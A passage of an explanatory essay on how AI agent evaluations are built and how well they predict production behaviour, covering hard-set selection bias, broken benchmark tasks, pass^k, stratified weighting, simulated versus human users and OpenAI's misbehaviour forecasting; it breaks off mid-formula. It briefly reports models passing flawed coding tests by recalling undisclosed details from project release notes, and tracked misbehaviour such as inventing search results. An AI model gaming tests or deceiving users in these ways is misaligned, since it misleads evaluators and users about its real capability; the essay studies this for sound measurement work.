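The quickest way to build a hard set is to run an existing agent and keep the tasks it fails. OpenAI built its main set of safety conversations in a similar way. Selecting tasks this way biases the results, even if every task is a real user request.

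Part of the bias comes from chance. Suppose a team runs its agent once on each of 1,000 requests. The agent has a 90% chance of handling each of the first 500 and a 50% chance of handling each of the others, so it fails about 50 of the first group and 250 of the second. The team keeps these 300 failures as its hard set, on which the agent has scored zero. But if the team runs the same agent again, it will pass about 170 of them, or 57%. If the team had made a useless change to the agent between the two runs, it could easily mistake this for a huge improvement.

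Choosing tasks that one agent failed also penalizes agents that resemble it. Leaving chance aside, suppose two new agents each fail 300 of the 1,000 requests. One is built on a related model and shares 240 of the original agent's 300 failures, while the other shares only 120. Both score 70% on the 1,000 requests, but on the hard set the first scores 20% and the second 60%.

*Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) found that, in tests of language understanding, the ranking of models changed depending on which model had filtered the questions. On two datasets, filtering also left all the models scoring between about 35% and 45%, so a few questions could change a model's rank. Today's models are much stronger, but the bias comes from how the questions are selected and should affect any set built this way.

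Using several models to choose the tasks makes an eval depend less on any one of them. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) did this in *Humanity's First Exam*, a benchmark of 544 short prompts that people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. They kept a first draft of a prompt only if at least one of five models failed it at least once in four attempts. Sixteen of the 18 models they tested came out after they had collected the prompts, so few models were tested on questions chosen for their own mistakes. Even so, Kelly and colleagues caution that the prompts expose models' blind spots and are not "a uniform sample of everyday queries". A model that fails 3% of them probably fails a smaller share of the equally simple questions people ask it every day.

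The benchmark also shows that people's sense of difficulty is a poor guide to what is hard for a model. Across 19 categories of prompt, those that people found harder tended to be easier for models. People did worst on logical deduction, which models almost always got right, while models did poorly at counting objects and reading text in images. A team that chooses tasks its staff find difficult could end up with an eval that is easy for its agent.

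### Why the last unsolved tasks are often broken

As agents improve, broken tasks make up a larger share of the benchmark tasks they haven't solved. Suppose 50 of a benchmark's 500 tasks are broken, so that even correct solutions fail. When agents solve half of the 450 sound tasks, broken tasks make up 18% of those still unsolved. When they solve 95% of the sound tasks, that share rises to 69%.

In SWE-bench Verified, for example, three experts had reviewed each of the 500 coding problems to remove faulty tasks. By early 2026 progress had slowed, with the best score rising from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of the 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the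 138, or about 82.

The most common flaw, in 35.5% of the audited problems, was a test that required a particular implementation. In one case, the tests import a function called "get_annotation", which the problem description never mentions, so a correct fix that uses any other name fails. Another 18.8% had tests for features that the description didn't mention. One problem describes a single bug in a mathematical function, but its tests come from a change that fixed three bugs, so models often fixed the described bug and still failed.

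The 82 flawed problems are about 16% of the benchmark. If correct solutions always failed them, an agent without prior knowledge of the projects could score at most about 84%. But GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and in at least one case its reasoning showed that it remembered a parameter from the project's release notes that the tests required but the description did not. All the models OpenAI tested could reproduce some of the original fixes or details of the problem descriptions. A higher score near the top of the scale may therefore reflect better memory of the projects instead of better programming.

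The 59.4% fault rate applies only to problems that o3 had trouble with, and the rate is probably lower among the rest. But a team that wanted a harder version of the benchmark would choose those same difficult problems, so most of its hard set would be faulty.

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, which has longer tasks. The best score on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited it and withdrew the recommendation. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken. If both figures are right, the best model must have passed at least a third of the broken tasks. This is possible because some tests are too weak and accept incomplete fixes, and because a model may recall or guess what an overly strict test requires. Broken tasks can therefore raise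 a score as well as lower it, so a team has to check both passes and failures.

### Longer work, vaguer requests and puzzles

A team can also write harder tasks instead of selecting them. Whether this brings the eval closer to production depends on what makes the new tasks difficult.

Longer tasks are harder because errors accumulate. An agent that must complete 20 steps, with a 98% chance of success at each, finishes 67% of the time. At 99% per step it finishes 82% of the time, so length also magnifies small differences between agents. Users increasingly bring long tasks, as Johnston, Holtz and colleagues found for Codex. However, each attempt at a long task costs more to run, and the grader has more work to check. A long task is also realistic only if its steps belong together. In a real project, an agent can notice and repair an early mistake, which 20 unrelated subtasks with all-or-nothing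 grading don't allow.

A vaguer request is still realistic if it leaves out only details that real users leave out. One hard task in CRMAgentBench asks about a marketing campaign's return on investment without giving the campaign's ID number, which the agent has to find. Plenty of marketing staff would ask that way, much as a programmer might paste in an error and write "fix", as in CursorBench. A team could make the task harder still by also withholding the campaign's name, but few users would leave that out unless they expected the agent to ask for it.

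Vague requests also need a more flexible grader or a simulated user who can answer questions. Otherwise the team may recreate the faults that OpenAI found in its audits, where tests enforced requirements that the description left out, and an agent will fail because it could not guess them.

A designer can make puzzles like BrowseComp's as hard as necessary and still have a single short answer to check. In *DeepSearchQA*, Gupta, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) object that this format rewards agents for finding one obscure fact, whereas many people who do research want a complete list, such as every clinical trial of mRNA vaccines that began in 2024. To make such a list, an agent must combine many sources, recognize duplicates and decide when to stop looking.

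DeepSearchQA introduces a benchmark of the same name that requires complete lists as answers, but it also shows how hard it is to avoid writing puzzles. In one task, a video game fan wants to know which consoles sold over 100 million units, had a 32-bit processor and came from a company with assets above 1.76 trillion yen in 2010. The question is easy to grade because it has a definite answer, but it is hard to imagine a fan asking it.

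*From Simple QA to Deep Research* (2026) also distinguishes chained search questions from open-ended research. Designers of search benchmarks can increase difficulty by chaining questions so that the agent needs each answer for the next question. In open-ended research, the parts have to serve a common goal, and there may be many good answers and ways to reach them. An agent could get better at following chains without getting better at deciding which questions matter.

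### Requiring success every time

A team can also make an eval harder by keeping the same tasks and requiring the agent to succeed at each one repeatedly. In τ-bench, Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k (read "pass hat k"), the chance that an agent succeeds in all of k independent attempts at a task, averaged over tasks. If an agent succeeds c times in n attempts, the estimate for that task is C(c, k) / C(n, k), the fraction of possible groups of k attempts in which every attempt succeeded. By contrast, pass@k is the chance of at least one success in k attempts, so it rises with k while pass^k falls.

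An agent that succeeds 90% of the time on every task has a pass^10 of about 35% (0.9¹⁰). An agent that always succeeds on 90% of the tasks and never on the rest has the same average pass rate, but its pass^10 is 90%. The average pass rate doesn't distinguish these agents, although the first needs to become more consistent and the second needs a specific ability it lacks.

Real agents fall between these extremes. GPT-4o, an older model, passed about 61% of the retail tasks in τ-bench on a single attempt and about 25% on all eight attempts. If it had been equally likely to pass every task, it would have passed only about 2% of them on all eight attempts, so it must have been reliable on a sizable minority.

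Kelly and colleagues make the requirement stricter by grouping their prompts into families of four close variants. A model gets credit for a family only if it answers all four prompts correctly on all four attempts, 16 answers in all. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 97.8% on single attempts and 92.4% on this measure, while Claude Opus 5.5 scored 91.2% and 63.0%. The gap between them grew from 6.6 points to 29.4. On average across the 18 models, about half of the lost credit came from prompts the model never got right, and the rest from prompts it got right only sometimes.

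Much of the wider gap's apparent gain in power to separate models comes from collecting more answers. The agents from earlier pass 95% and 97% of 200 easy tasks. If every task is equally hard and each agent attempts each one ten times, their pass^10 scores are 60% and 74%, which is 3.0 standard errors apart. The plain averages of each agent's 2,000 attempts differ by only 2 points, but that is now 3.2 standard errors, so the averages separate the agents slightly better. For comparing agents, pass^k is mainly useful for showing which one is more consistent.

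The value of pass^k for forecasting depends on how people use the agent. Banerjee argues for pass^k because users experience a single interaction, not an average. But if the tasks are representative, the chance that a single interaction goes well is the ordinary pass rate. Pass^k measures how often an agent could repeat the same work without a failure. That matters to a company that runs an unattended process every night, and much less to a customer who contacts an airline once a year.

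### Sampling hard tasks and weighting them back

A team can include many hard tasks in its eval and still get a usable forecast of production performance by using stratified sampling. It sorts production requests into types, called strata, samples the harder types more heavily, and records each request's chance of selection. If it samples one in 1,000 routine requests and one in 200 long ones, each routine task stands for 1,000 requests and each long task for 200. Weighting the results by these numbers restores the production mix.

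A team gets the most precise forecast from a fixed number of tasks by choosing the number of each type in proportion to pₖ√(sₖ(1 − sₖ)), where pₖ is the type's share of production and sₖ is the agent's success rate on it. Types that are common or unpredictable therefore get more tasks. The team won't know the success rates in advance, but a rough guess from an earlier version is enough. Agent A succeeds on 95% of routine requests, 50% of ambiguous ones and 30% of long ones, and these types make up 40%, 35% and 25% of production. For 200 tasks, the best allocation is about 46 routine, 93 ambiguous and 61 long.

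| Routine / ambiguous / long tasks | Raw score | Weighted score | Standard error of the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 180 / 10 / 10 (the original easy eval) | 89.5% | 63% | 6.6 points |
| 20 / 60 / 120 (the hard eval) | 42.5% | 63% | 3.2 points |
| Simple random sample, about 80 / 70 / 50 | 63% | not weighted | 3.4 points |
| Exactly 80 / 70 / 50 | 63% | 63% | 2.8 points |
| 46 / 93 / 61 (the best allocation) | 54.25% | 63% | 2.7 points |

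With the best allocation, the raw score of 54% is misleadingly low, but the weighted score is 63%, the same as a random sample would give on average. The weighted score's standard error is 2.7 points, compared with 3.4 for the random sample. A simple random sample would need about 330 tasks to be as precise.

Most of the improvement comes from fixing the number of tasks of each type, which already lowers the error to 2.8 points. Oversampling the harder types makes the forecast only slightly more precise, but it gives the team 154 ambiguous and long tasks instead of 120, and the team learns the most about how to improve the agent from these tasks.

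Weighting also makes the hard eval from the earlier comparison a reasonable forecast, if its tasks of each type are a random sample of that type. The same is true of the easy eval in principle, but its standard error is 6.6 points because only 20 of its tasks represent over half of the production mix, and weighting can't make up for that small sample. The weights can also change with the product. With weights for the mostly routine product, the same results would correctly put agent A ahead of agent B.

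In *Efficient Benchmarking in Production*, She and Lin (2026) apply a related method to an analytics agent with tens of thousands of monthly users, whose 519-question benchmark takes about three hours to run. They sorted the questions by difficulty, divided them into equal groups, and took one question from the middle of each group to represent the rest. With 200 questions, the weighted score differed from the full benchmark's by an average of 1.43 points, compared with 1.79 for random samples. The same subset also worked on five other families of agents, with an average error of 1.49 points.

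A more complex method that chose each question based on the agent's previous answers had an error of only 1.03 points, but She and Lin deployed the fixed subset because it was simpler to run. They also advise running the full benchmark periodically to check the estimate. Their results show that a weighted subset can recover a benchmark's score, but because company analysts wrote the questions, they don't show that the score matches production performance.

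Weighting can even correct the score on a set built from tasks an earlier agent failed, as long as the team also keeps some tasks that agent passed. In the example with 1,000 requests, suppose the team keeps all 300 failures and a random 70 of the 700 successes. When the same agent runs again, it passes about 170 of the 300 earlier failures and 53 of the 70 earlier successes, for a raw score of 60%. Each of the 70 stands for ten requests, so the weighted score is (170 + 530) / 1,000, or 70%, which is the agent's true success rate. If the team had discarded all the successes, no weights could have recovered that rate.

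Request types missing from the eval cause the same problem. Suppose the 63% applies to only nine-tenths of production requests, and the other tenth include photographs, which the eval lacks. Overall success could then be anywhere from 56.7%, if the agent fails all the requests with photographs, to 66.7%, if it handles every one. The team can narrow that range only by testing the agent on some of those requests.

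Weighting also does not correct fidelity error. In the original example, that error made the score 6.75 points too high, 2.5 times the standard error of 2.7 points. Adding more tasks of the same kind would shrink the standard error, but the score would stay near 63%.

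## Experiments that keep the task and change the request or the user

A team can measure part of its fidelity error directly by running the same tasks twice and changing one feature of the test. For example, the agent might get a detailed bug report in one run and a single line from a hurried developer in the other, or a language model might play the customer in one run and a person in the other. Because the tasks are identical, a different task mix can't explain any change in the pass rate.

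Researchers have run such experiments on coding, customer service and medical advice. In each field AI usually did worse under the more realistic condition, but the drop ranged from about 6 percentage points for sparser coding requests to about 60 for medical advice.

### The same coding task with less information

*RealSWE* compares 718 developer requests with 1,229 problem statements from SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro. The requests come from SWE-chat, a collection of coding sessions published by Baumann and colleagues. The researchers took the first message of each session and kept those that users had written themselves to ask for new code or a bug fix.

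A language model sorted the contents of every request by type of information. A bug report can contain the problem, the behavior the user wanted, steps to reproduce the bug, details of the software environment, and extras such as links or dates. A feature request can contain the feature, the reason for wanting it, and extras.

In 88% of the real messages, users gave only the problem or feature, sometimes with extras, compared with 7% of the benchmark problems. The real messages still averaged 1,427 characters, probably because developers paste in long error messages, which count as part of the problem.

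To measure the effect of the missing information, the researchers chose 381 benchmark problems whose descriptions contained every kind of information. For some bug reports, they added the environment details themselves. They kept only the parts of each description that SWE-chat users typically provide and had a language model rewrite the result in a casual, direct style. One of the new requests, for the web framework Django, reads in full: "Add a `skip-checks` option to the `runserver` command." The code and the tests that grade the fix stayed the same.

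Seven models attempted both versions of every problem three times, in the same simple harness. All seven solved fewer problems when given the sparse requests, by an average of 6.4 percentage points. The drop ranged from 4.0 points for MiniMax M3 (34.1% to 30.1%) to 8.0 for DeepSeek V4 Pro (53.9% to 45.9%). It averaged 9.1 points on bug fixes and 3.7 on feature requests. The seven did not include the strongest coding models of the time, which may be better or worse at filling in what a user leaves out.

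The researchers then removed one kind of information at a time, using four of the models.

| Information | Real requests that include it | Benchmark problems that include it | Average loss when removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desired behavior (bug fixes) | 5.4% | 73.5% | 8.0 points |
| Steps to reproduce (bug fixes) | 8.9% | 66.9% | No clear loss |
| Environment (bug fixes) | 3.3% | 25.9% | No clear loss |
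| Extras (bug fixes) | 26.9% | 47.8% | No clear loss |
| Motivation (feature requests) | 8.9% | 96.1% | 3.4 points |

Removing the reproduction steps, environment details and extras together lowered scores by only 1.8 points on average. Removing the desired behavior lowered every model's score by at least 7 points. Removing the motivation caused a statistically significant loss for only one of the four models. Changing the style while keeping all the information had no significant effect on any of them.

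This may be because an agent can inspect the environment and often reproduce a bug itself, but can't always tell from the code what the user wanted. An eval designer who shortens every description may therefore cut details that make no difference and keep the one that real users leave out.

The sparse requests also changed the ranking. DeepSeek V4 Pro stayed first and MiniMax M3 last, but MiMo V2.5 Pro rose from fourth to second, passing Qwen3.7 Plus and DeepSeek V4 Flash. MiMo also cost 6.5 cents per task, compared with 16.1 for Qwen3.7 Plus, so the choice between them could matter to a buyer.

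The evidence for this reversal is much weaker than the evidence for the average drop. Qwen3.7 Plus led by 1.0 point on the original problems and trailed by 0.5 on the sparse ones. The researchers' statistical test counts a problem as solved if at least two of the three attempts succeeded. By that measure, the gap between the two models shifted by 3.7 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.7 to 7.3. But seven models make 21 pairs, so chance could easily produce one shift of that size. A cautious buyer would treat models within a point or two of each other as tied on either version.

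### How much of the drop would users notice?

The 6.4 points are not a direct estimate of what developers lose in production, partly because of the grading. Problems in SWE-Bench Pro come with a list of requirements that the tests check, and the researchers merged this list into the description before splitting it up. Removing the desired behavior can therefore remove the requirements being tested. A developer who never said what they wanted might be happy with any of several fixes, but only one may pass the tests. Part of the drop could come from the same fault that OpenAI found in its audits, where agents failed because they could not guess an unstated requirement.

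The choice of problems probably also enlarges the drop. All 192 bug reports stated the desired behavior before the researchers removed it, but about a quarter of the bug reports in the two benchmarks never stated it, so the same edit would remove less information from them.

The 88% figure also depends on what counts as a real request. The researchers began with 1,589 first messages and discarded 871, mostly because a tool or a language model had written them. Of these, 523 were output from the planning mode of Claude Code, in which the agent drafts a plan before it starts work. Discarding them makes sense in a study of how people write, but the agent that does the work receives the plan whoever wrote it. If the 523 were included and all went beyond a bare statement of the problem, the share of sparse requests would fall to about half.

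The most important limitation is that *RealSWE* gives the agent one message and one attempt, while real users can follow up. SWE-chat sessions average about 13 user prompts, and in about half of those prompts the user interrupts the agent or objects to its work. When Baumann and colleagues sorted sessions by how the user behaved, the most common type was the "expert nitpicker", who has a stable goal and meticulously corrects the agent's output. In SessionFarmer, an eval built from production records, requirements also arrive in later turns.

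A developer who writes only that a function crashes on empty input can add, after seeing a bad fix, that it should return an empty list. The missing detail then leads to a correction instead of a failed task. Suppose that sparse requests lower first-attempt success from 50% to 43.6%, and that one follow-up message repairs half of the failures with either kind of request. Final success would be 75% with detailed requests and 71.8% with sparse ones, so the gap would shrink from 6.4 points to 3.2. It would be even smaller if follow-ups were especially good at repairing failures caused by missing information.

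This only works if the user notices that something is wrong. Baumann and colleagues found that agents rarely ask for clarification, so the user has to do most of the checking. A user who commits the code without reading it would keep the bad fix, so for that user the drop on the first attempt is close to the real loss. The result is therefore most relevant to agents that work unsupervised.

### The same shopping task with a person as the customer

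A customer-service eval needs someone to play the customer, and who plays it can change the score. Seshadri and colleagues ran all 115 retail tasks in τ-bench with the same agent, and its success rate ranged from 67.0% to 75.9% depending on which language model played the customer. A developer who upgrades the agent and the simulated customer together could easily mistake the effect of an easier customer for an improvement in the agent.

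To compare simulated users with people, they recruited participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Each participant read the customer's instructions for four tasks and chatted with the agent, which was always GPT-4o. Participants were asked to behave naturally but not invent facts, and the benchmark's usual program graded the results. The agent's success rate on the 18 tasks was 45.2% with American participants. This was close to its rate with simulated users only because larger differences at the six levels of difficulty partly cancelled out, as the second section described.

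Seshadri and colleagues measure these differences with a calibration error:

calibration error = Σ wᵢ |hᵢ − mᵢ|

Here hᵢ is the agent's success rate with people on tasks at difficulty level i, mᵢ is its success rate with simulated customers on the same tasks, and wᵢ is the share of human attempts at that level. Taking absolute values prevents an overestimate at one level from cancelling an underestimate at another. For the American participants, this gives the 15.1 points reported earlier. The largest contributions came from tasks the agent had never solved with simulated customers and tasks it had solved in three of five runs.

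This measure is flawed because the success rates and the tasks' difficulty levels come from the same five simulated runs. The agent would solve some of the "never solved" tasks on another attempt even with the same simulated customer (see the second section), an effect known as regression to the mean.

The size of the regression to the mean depends on how the tasks' true success rates are distributed. If they were spread evenly between 0% and 100%, tasks that failed all five runs would succeed about 14% of the time on further runs, and tasks that passed all five would succeed about 86% of the time. The calibration error would then be about 8.6 points even if the simulated customers behaved exactly like people. Having only three tasks at each level would increase the error further. Regression to the mean could therefore account for more than half of the 15.1 points. It alone would probably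 not raise success on the hardest tasks to the 30.8% that the agent achieved with people.

In a follow-up experiment, Seshadri and colleagues told the simulated customers to use fewer polite phrases and ran each task five more times. Eleven of the 18 tasks moved to a different difficulty level, which the researchers took as a sign that difficulty is sensitive to how simulated customers behave. But if true success rates are evenly spread, rerunning the tasks with the original simulated customers would also move about 11 of them on average.

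Comparisons between groups of participants don't have this problem, because all the groups worked with the same agent on the same set of tasks. The agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with White Americans who mostly spoke Standard American English, and 39.4% of the time with Black Americans who mostly spoke African American Vernacular English. The difference remained statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. The gap was widest among people aged 55 and over (52.1% compared with 33.4%), though only 22 people in that age group spoke the vernacular. Among participants aged 18 to 34, success rates in India, Kenya and Nigeria were between 43.5% and 46.2%, and the differences between countries were not significant.

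Because the researchers selected participants by race and dialect together, they cannot tell whether wording caused the difference. One clue is that the agent took the right kind of action with the wrong details, such as the wrong item, in 39.0% of conversations with speakers of the vernacular, compared with 25.2% for speakers of Standard American English. This could mean that the agent misunderstood speakers of the vernacular more often.

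The simulated customers produced a single success rate for everyone, so they could not show such a difference. Their calibration error was 20.3 points for speakers of the vernacular and 11.7 for speakers of Standard American English. Some of that gap is automatic, because if the agent does 10.6 points worse with a group than with simulated customers on average, the group's calibration error must be at least about 10.6. Still, the simulated score would mislead a shop more if its customers resembled the first group than if they resembled the second.

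Simulated customers can also mislead a team about what to fix. The researchers read 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with people. They blamed the agent alone for 48.9% of the simulated failures but 24.5% of the failures with people, where the user was more often at fault. A team that read only simulated transcripts might work on the agent's tool use when it would do better to help customers notice that they had confirmed the wrong item.

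### When more human-like customers give worse forecasts

In the larger comparison described in the second section, Zhou and colleagues tested a newer agent, GPT-5.2, with people and with 31 models playing the customer. The agent did better with most of the models than with people, and differences in how they wrote may explain why. People wrote three words or fewer in 29.0% of their messages, compared with 1.0% for GPT-4o as the customer. GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of its messages, compared with 15.3% for people. In one task, a participant who wanted to return an air purifier answered a request for identification with just "Daiki Johnson 80273" and needed eight turns to finish. The simulated customer gave its details in full sentences and needed three turns.

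This study avoids the regression problem because it sets each task's difficulty by the agent's average success across all the simulated customers, instead of its success with the one under test. Three separate groups of people also attempted every task, and the calibration error between one group's results and another's was 8.1 points. With GPT-4o as the customer, the error was 9.6 points, close to that human baseline. With the newer GPT-5.1, it was 17.2 points, so a more capable model does not necessarily simulate customers more accurately.

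One remedy is to tell the simulated customer to act more like a person. Zhou and colleagues tried this on 50 tasks by instructing GPT-5-mini, as the customer, to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty, push back, and show frustration after mistakes.

| GPT-5-mini as the customer | Standard instructions | More human-like instructions | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polite messages | 44% | 28% | 11% |
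| Share of words in the first two messages | 43% | 38% | 32% |
| Messages expressing uncertainty | 7% | 13% | 6% |
| Calibration error | 18 points | 29 points | – |

The new instructions made the simulated customer less polite and less inclined to volunteer everything at the start, as intended. But they also made it twice as hesitant as a person, and results with it matched results with people less closely than before. An agent may fail in such a test because of hesitation that real customers wouldn't show. A team therefore can't assume its forecast has improved because the transcripts look more natural, though the experiment is too small to rule out that better instructions could work.

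In *MIMESIS*, Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated user instead of instructing a model to act as one. They trained small open models on 21.2 million examples to predict what a person would write next in a conversation, then used 2,155 conversations in which people had recorded why they sent their messages and what they thought of the replies.

A language model used these records to identify 13 habits that make users difficult to serve. The most common was judging an answer by a standard the user had never mentioned. Others included ignoring questions and adding requirements after the work had started. Phan and colleagues then rewarded the simulated user for showing these habits at plausible moments in customer-support conversations.

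They tested the result and other models on τ-bench. They measured how closely each simulated customer matched people's writing style and how closely the agent's results with that customer matched its results with people.

| Who played the customer | Match to people's style (0–100) | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Osim-8B, another trained simulated user | 62.1 | 13.5 points |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 59.8 | 19.2 points |
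| Qwen3-8B | 58.7 | 46.9 points |
| GPT-5.5 | 55.2 | 18.8 points |
| MIMESIS-9B | 51.8 | 6.9 points |
| A different group of people | 87.4 | 8.1 points |

MIMESIS-9B wrote the least like a person of the five models but had the most accurate results. Qwen3-8B wrote about as much like a person as Gemini 3.8 Flash did, yet its calibration error was more than twice as large. One possible reason is that a small model can sound like a customer but lose track of what the customer wants. In a study by Zhou and colleagues, the agent succeeded less often with several small models than with people, and the researchers suspected that those models had this problem.

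The calibration errors in the table call for some caution because they may compare a newer agent with simulated customers against an older agent with real people. Phan and colleagues report a 63.6% success rate for a GPT-5.5 agent with real users, exactly the figure Zhou and colleagues measured with GPT-5.2. The table's figures for people also match Zhou and colleagues' study, which suggests that Phan and colleagues reused the older human results.

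Suppose GPT-5.5 would succeed with people 75% of the time. An error of 6.9 points means it succeeded with MIMESIS-9B at most 70.5% of the time, so MIMESIS-9B would be making the tasks too hard. The large commercial models, with which it succeeded 82.4% to 84.4% of the time, would be making the tasks too easy by 7 to 9 points instead of about 20. Only a new round of human conversations with GPT-5.5 could show which is closer to real users.

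Kantharuban and Mueller (2026), in *CUEing User Simulators*, also compared how closely simulated users resemble real ones with how accurately they reproduce the agent's results, and found that the two measures rank simulation methods differently. Their method, CUE, converts a recorded conversation into numbers that describe the user's behavior, then turns these into written instructions that any language model can follow. It can imitate a particular person or generate new users. Using conversations from the study by Zhou and colleagues, they tested whether an agent that had succeeded with a participant also succeeded with the imitation of that participant. CUE reproduced the real results better than the other persona-based methods, although its imitations were not always the most natural or the closest to the participant.

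That is a more demanding test than matching an average, but the instructions might contain hints about how the conversation ended. To imitate a participant, CUE processes the whole conversation, including the agent's replies. Kantharuban and Mueller trained it to ignore the task and its outcome but acknowledge that they can't guarantee this. Newly generated users don't have this problem, so they better indicate how CUE would perform on an agent that no person has tried.

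A team that uses simulated customers can run the same test on a small scale by having people attempt a sample of the eval's tasks with the current agent, then choosing the simulated customer whose results match theirs on each type of task. Zhou and colleagues advise using one set of human conversations to improve a simulated customer and another to check it. Otherwise the team may tune it to the quirks of a few participants.

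### The same medical scenario with a member of the public

The largest gap of this kind comes from the randomized medical trial whose results Raman and colleagues analyzed, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026). Bean, Payne and colleagues gave 1,298 people in the United Kingdom written scenarios, such as a student who develops a terrible headache on a night out, and asked what the condition might be and what the patient should do, from managing it at home to calling an ambulance. They randomly assigned each person to one of three chatbots or to a control group, whose members could use whatever they normally would, such as a search engine.

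As described in the second section, the models alone identified conditions about 95% of the time, compared with 34% for people who used them. The gap was smaller for choosing the right course of action, at 56.3% for the models alone and less than 44.2% for people who used them. These people did no better than the control group on either measure.

The control group makes this trial more informative than the coding and customer-service experiments, which compare one version of a test with another. It suggests that these chatbots didn't help at all with these scenarios, while a developer who saw only the drop could conclude that they helped less than expected.

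In the transcripts, people often left out symptoms, so the chatbot had less information than in the direct test. The chatbots still mentioned a relevant condition in about two-thirds of conversations, but many participants then gave a different answer. An eval that graded only the chatbot's messages would count those conversations as successes. These communication failures help explain why the drop was so much larger than in customer service, where the agent files the return itself and the customer only has to confirm it.

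The researchers also had language models play the patients. These simulated patients identified a relevant condition about 60% of the time, so they reproduced some of the drop but far from all of it. Their results did little to predict which scenarios people would find difficult. The simulated patients were probably better than people at reporting every symptom and at picking out the important part of a long reply.

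The trial used GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, which are now old. Newer models may ask better questions or give clearer advice, but finding out would require another trial, because a higher score on the direct test could not show it. The older models had already scored about 95% on that test at identifying conditions.

### Assigned goals and recruited participants

People in these studies pursue someone else's goal. In one task that Seshadri and colleagues used, the participant has to exchange a skateboard for a shorter bamboo one, ask for all the options and their prices, choose the most expensive, and also exchange a garden hose. If the participant forgets the hose, the database ends up wrong and the agent fails the task. A real customer who wants a different hose is less likely to forget it, and can come back if they do. The researchers attributed 62.2% of the failures they read in conversations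 with people to the user alone. Some of these were presumably role-playing mistakes that real customers wouldn't make, so the 45.2% success rate may underestimate how often the agent would succeed in production.

To remove such slips, Zhou and colleagues had a language model judge whether each participant had followed the instructions with reasonable effort, and kept only the conversations that passed. A researcher also judged 51 conversations and agreed with the model on 43. But real customers can be careless too, and the filter may remove some of the behavior that makes them hard to serve, so the 63.6% success rate could be too high.

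Recruited participants also have little at stake. A customer who is owed a refund may argue, exaggerate, or give up and phone the shop, but a participant has no money to recover. On the 50 tasks in the experiment with human-like instructions, only 1.3% of participants' messages contained words of emotion or frustration. The developers in SWE-chat, who were working on their own projects, pushed back in nearly half of their turns. Coding and shopping differ in many ways, but the contrast suggests that people object more when the result matters to them.

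These experiments also don't measure the mix of tasks in production. The 18 retail tasks include equal numbers at each level of difficulty by design, so no shop should expect 45.2% of its conversations to succeed. The drops can't serve as standard penalties to subtract from any score either, because they vary between agents and overlap. People who play customers write vaguer requests as well as less patient ones, so subtracting one penalty for vague requests and another for human users would count some failures twice.

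The design is more useful when a team applies it to its own eval. The team could sample tasks of each type, rewrite the requests to match those in its logs, and run the same agent on both versions. The difference in scores for each type estimates how much of the fidelity error comes from the wording of requests. Weighting these differences by each type's share of production gives the effect on the overall forecast. Replacing simulated users with recruited customers could similarly estimate how much of the error comes from the simulation. Recruited customers aren't seeking their own refunds, however, so the team has to look at real sessions to find out how the agent does with people who are.

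## Forecasts made before release and checked afterwards

A developer with users can turn their recent conversations into a test for its next model, then check after the release whether the test predicted the model's behavior. Williams and colleagues did this at OpenAI with a method called Deployment Simulation, and compared its forecasts with forecasts from a set of hard prompts. Their study is probably the most direct comparison of hard and representative prompts, although they forecast how often a model would misbehave rather than how often it would complete tasks.

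Forecasts based on the representative conversations predicted large changes in misbehavior better than those based on the hard prompts, but overall they were no better than assuming that the new model would misbehave as often as the old one. The largest errors came from differences between the test environment and the real product, not from using the wrong conversations.

### From old conversations to a forecast

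Suppose OpenAI is about to replace GPT-5.2 with GPT-5.4 in ChatGPT. The simulation has five steps:

1. The researchers pick users' messages to GPT-5.2 at random. They keep each conversation up to the chosen message and delete the rest.
2. GPT-5.4 writes the next reply, in an environment that resembles ChatGPT as closely as possible.
3. An automated audit searches these replies for new kinds of misbehavior.
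4. A language model checks every reply for each known kind of misbehavior, using fixed instructions. The share of replies it flags is the forecast.
5. After the release, the same grader checks a sample of GPT-5.4's real replies, and the researchers compare the two rates.

The users' messages are real, so the method needs no simulated user. But the simulation stops after one reply, so it can't show how users would have responded to GPT-5.4. Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns in preliminary experiments and found no meaningful improvement. Because the same grader produces both rates, a correct forecast doesn't prove that the grader is right. If it misses half of a model's lies before the release, it will probably miss half of them afterwards too.

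The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, from August 2025 to March 2026. The researchers tracked 20 kinds of misbehavior. Eleven were disallowed content, such as harassment or help with violent crime, and most of the other nine were forms of deception, such as inventing search results. The conversations came only from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The researchers also left out enterprise accounts, coding agents and conversations with attached files, so the forecasts apply to only part of OpenAI's traffic.

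### What a failure rate on hard prompts means for users

The hard prompts, which OpenAI calls Challenging Prompts, are real conversations in which earlier models misbehaved. OpenAI said in its GPT-5 system card that it had made such a set harder than its standard safety tests to provide a useful signal. By GPT-5.4, OpenAI described the standard tests as relatively saturated. The GPT-5.4 card, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) and *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) also include the GPT-6 Astra card's warning that error rates on the hard set do not represent average traffic.

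GPT-5.4 produced disallowed content on 21.0% of the hard prompts about harassment, but in only 63 of every 100,000 real replies. The hard-set rate is about 330 times the real one for harassment and about 61 times for sexual content, so dividing every hard-set rate by the same number wouldn't give the real rates. On the hard prompts, disallowed harassment was three times as common as disallowed sexual content, but in production sexual content was about 1.7 times as common as harassment.

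To turn these failure rates into forecasts, Williams and colleagues fitted a line for each category:

log(production rate) = α × log(failure rate on hard prompts) + β

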